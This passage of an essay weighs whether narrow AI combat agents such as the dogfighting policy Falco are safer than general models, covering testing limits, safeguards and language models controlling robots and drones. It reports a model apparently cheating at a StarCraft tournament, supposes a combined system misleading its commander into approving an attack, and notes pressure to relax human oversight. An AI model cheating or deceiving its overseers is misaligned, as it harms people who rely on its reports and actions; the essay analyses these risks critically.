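In his comparison with chess, Aguirre also says that narrow AI has predictable scope and behavior but can have unpredictable results. An unexpected chess move harms nobody, but in a dogfight the unexpected result may be a jet that flies straight at another one, as Falco did in its head-on gun attacks.

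The agent can also attack the wrong aircraft. Falco's inputs did not include who was inside the other plane. If somebody connected the same policy to a real jet and gave it an airliner's position and speed, it would treat the airliner as an opponent that turns slowly and never shoots back. It would have no reason to hold its fire and would probably shoot the airliner down. A person or another system therefore has to identify the target.

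Narrowness may even make some failures more likely. Aguirre acknowledges that narrow systems may have weaknesses in unusual situations, including weaknesses an opponent can exploit. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where the task looks narrow but doing it reliably enough takes a lot of knowledge about the world. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child to follow. A pilot who sees an opponent behave oddly may suspect a trap, a damaged aircraft or an attempt to surrender, but a dogfighting agent lacks the background knowledge to account for any of these.

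The way Lockheed Martin's agent broke off its attacks in the final may have been a weakness of this type. Banger found no such weakness in Falco in five fights, but that was a short search, and he was also defending himself.

Being narrow also doesn't remove the danger of misuse, and a general model can have an advantage here. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that general models have become useful to people who want to misuse them for surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic can add safeguards on its own platform, and a general model can refuse a request. A policy like Falco is a file of numbers that works for anyone who has the file and a compatible aircraft, including people who would misuse it.

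### Can the argument be repaired?

It is fair to read Aguirre's criterion as covering only the loss of control of AI, not every way a machine can hurt people. He thinks society can govern the risks of AI tools as it does those of other powerful technologies, and he reserves his warnings about the end of the human era for general systems. But a defender of narrow systems who relies on this reading gives up the claim that a narrow combat agent is safe.

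Aguirre's liability rules would also affect ordinary accidents. He wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems partly because fault is hard to trace when nobody understands how an AI works. Narrow neural networks have the same problem. Lockheed Martin's engineers had full access to their agent and still could only suspect why it turned away at 800 feet. Without strict liability, if a similar agent killed someone, the family would have to prove carelessness with much less information. Aguirre's argument therefore seems to support strict liability for some narrow systems too.

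Another reply is that weapons can have their own rules, however narrow their AI is. Aguirre's footnote on virology allows for this, and the Pentagon already reviews autonomous weapons separately. However, a self-driving car can do without the extra liability partly because it is already heavily regulated. Combat agents are less regulated. Aguirre points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts military AI, and the UN talks in Geneva haven't produced a binding rule. Good rules could make a narrow combat agent acceptably safe, but its safety would then come mostly from the rules rather than from its being narrow.

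The most convincing reply is that people can test a narrow agent more fully than a general one. A general model can receive any text or image, and nobody can list everything it might do in response. A fight between two aircraft is much simpler and can be described with 14 numbers, since each jet has three for position, three for orientation and one for speed. Moving the whole fight over flat ground or turning it to a different compass heading makes no difference, which removes three of those numbers and leaves 11.

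Even 11 numbers have too many combinations to test them all. With ten values for each, there are 100 billion starting situations, and simulating them at a million fights a day would take about 274 years. But developers can test a random sample. If an agent completes a million random fights without a dangerous error, the true error rate in such fights is very likely below about three in a million. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a general model across everything people might ask of it.

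Relying on this figure is a problem because random tests can miss rare weaknesses and an enemy doesn't choose fights at random. A weakness that appears in one of every 10 million random fights would have only about a 10 percent chance of showing up in a million tests, but an enemy who discovered it could steer every fight toward it. Training other agents to search for such weaknesses helps, but it can't prove that none are left.

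The figure also applies only to the simulator. Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, and for a real jet the reason has to come partly from flying. Shield AI's agent had passed its simulated tests before pilots found that it rushed its gun attacks. Real flights are also much scarcer than simulated ones. On their own, 21 flights without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 13 percent per flight. A narrow agent is much easier to test, but it may still behave differently in a real fight than it did in testing.

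### One policy in three machines

Suppose developers train one policy and freeze it so that its skill no longer changes. They run it in a simulator, then in a jet with safety pilots, and finally in an armed uncrewed aircraft. The armed aircraft is hypothetical, but including it helps distinguish the policy's skill from the actions each machine makes possible.

| | Simulator | Jet with safety pilots | Armed uncrewed aircraft |
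|---|---|---|---|
| A bad maneuver | Loses a simulated fight | Can cause a crash | Can cause a crash |
| A shot at the wrong target | Changes the score | Changes the score, because the weapons are simulated | Can kill people |
| Who can step in | Nobody needs to | Pilots on board and automatic safety limits | A remote operator, if the data link works, and automatic limits |
| The opponent | A program or a volunteer | A pilot who follows training rules | An enemy looking for weaknesses |

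If the policy makes a dangerous error with probability $p$ in each fight, and safeguards stop a share $s$ of these errors in time, then the expected number of accidents in $n$ fights is

$$n\,p\,(1-s)$$

In an invented example, the same policy makes one dangerous error per 1,000 fights in a simulator, in the X-62 and in an armed aircraft. In the simulator, the error hurts nobody. In the X-62, if the safety pilots and automatic limits stop 99 percent of such errors, 1,000 fights lead to 0.01 accidents on average. If the armed aircraft's safeguards stop only half, the average is 0.5 accidents, fifty times as many.

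The real difference could be larger. A crash in a test usually endangers the people in two aircraft, while a missile fired at an airliner could kill hundreds. The error rate would probably rise too, because an enemy, unlike the test pilot, would try to cause errors. On the other hand, an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to be killed, which is a substantial benefit for the force that flies it but not for anyone else nearby.

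Aguirre's three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, barely distinguish these machines. Connecting the policy to a jet may make it autonomous in his sense, but adding a missile doesn't increase any of the three. The safety case he requires would distinguish them better, because it has to set a limit on the harm itself. For the same reason, a safety case that regulators approved for the unarmed jet shouldn't carry over to the armed one.

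Developers have already moved learned policies from the simulator to real jets, including the X-62A and the Gripen E. Putting them in armed aircraft looks further off. Olivier (2026) writes in *L'Air Force laisse une IA piloter un F-16 et le résultat est surprenant* that the AI in the US tests with a modified F-16 is far from going into combat alone.

### Will combat agents stay narrow?

General models are starting to control machines, so the protection that narrowness offers could be temporary. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models, the general systems behind chatbots, on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, and Anthropic's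 Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, but together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its ranking of robot controllers, ahead of systems designed for robots. Playground, which sells such evaluations, adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

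How well a model controls a machine depends heavily on how it is connected to it. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, and none could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The models did much better when they gave high-level commands to a policy that had already learned to walk. The perfect walking in the later test by Artificial Analysis may therefore have relied on a ready-made walking controller, though the models had also had four months to improve.

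Speed is a big obstacle to direct control. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning. At 0.4, a model acts once every 2.5 seconds. In that time, two jets closing at 1,600 feet per second would come 4,000 feet closer, and a 1.6-second head-on gun attack could begin and end without a command.

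*Realtime-Bench* (2026) measures what this slowness costs in games and web tasks where late actions can fail. In one of its settings, the clock advances with every token, or piece of text, that the model generates. If a model generates $n$ tokens before it acts, and the clock allows $\kappa$ tokens per second, the delay is

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

At 100 tokens per second, for example, 160 tokens of reasoning would use up the whole gun pass. A model that reasons less can act sooner but may choose badly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 479* that the best model passed 36 percent of the tasks in real time, whereas models that reasoned at length approached 70 or even 80 percent when the clock stopped for them.

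A slow general model could get around this by building a fast narrow one. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours and a graphics processor to train walking policies by reinforcement learning, and newer models generally did better. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft*. The best model's programs won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. General models can therefore build narrow controllers, but the *StarCraft* programs they wrote in an hour were much weaker than those people had developed over years.

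A general model could also give orders to a narrow agent that people have built. When Berman and colleagues let models supervise a trained robot-arm policy, older models made the arm perform much worse. The best new models came close to the policy's own performance and helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. In Autenrieb and Ostermann's *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model decided which interceptor should go after which threat in a missile-defense simulation.

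General models could enter the cockpit as advisers first. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that answers pilots' tactical questions from manuals but doesn't control anything. In a small test, three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, giving average ratings of 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the model.

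Suppose a language model chooses the targets and an agent like Falco flies the fights. The agent is still narrow, but the combined system is autonomous, general and intelligent, or at least much closer to being all three. Choosing targets doesn't require fast reactions, so the language model's slowness offers little protection. Regulators who looked only at the flying agent would misclassify the system.

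Aguirre favors combining AI components if people can understand and monitor what passes between them. He also warns that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. A combined system could be safer than Falco in some ways, since a language model has a concept of an airliner and could interpret an order to avoid starting a war. But it would bring back dangers that narrowness removed. For example, it could give its commander a misleading reason to approve an attack, which Falco could not do.

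General models also have more ways to break the rules. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays a report by the gaming site Kotaku that the model apparently cheated during a *StarCraft* tournament. Falco could exploit the simulator's scoring, but it had no access to anything outside the fight.

The remaining limits may not last long. *Robot-Use Agents* names delay and reliability as the main problems with letting language models operate robots, but suggests that both can probably be overcome. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* gives a sense of how close language models are to operating small drones. The task was to find a particular person in an office and follow them. On four of five subtasks, Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat a baseline built by people working with AI. On the real drone, it followed the person more closely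 than the baseline did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Anthropic expects that once models reliably pass such baselines, people will feel pressure to treat human oversight as a burden instead of a safeguard. Programmers used to approve almost every action their coding agents took, but within months they were letting the agents work on long tasks with little supervision. In air combat, people would probably feel the same pressure to let agents choose targets, a decision people still have time to make themselves.
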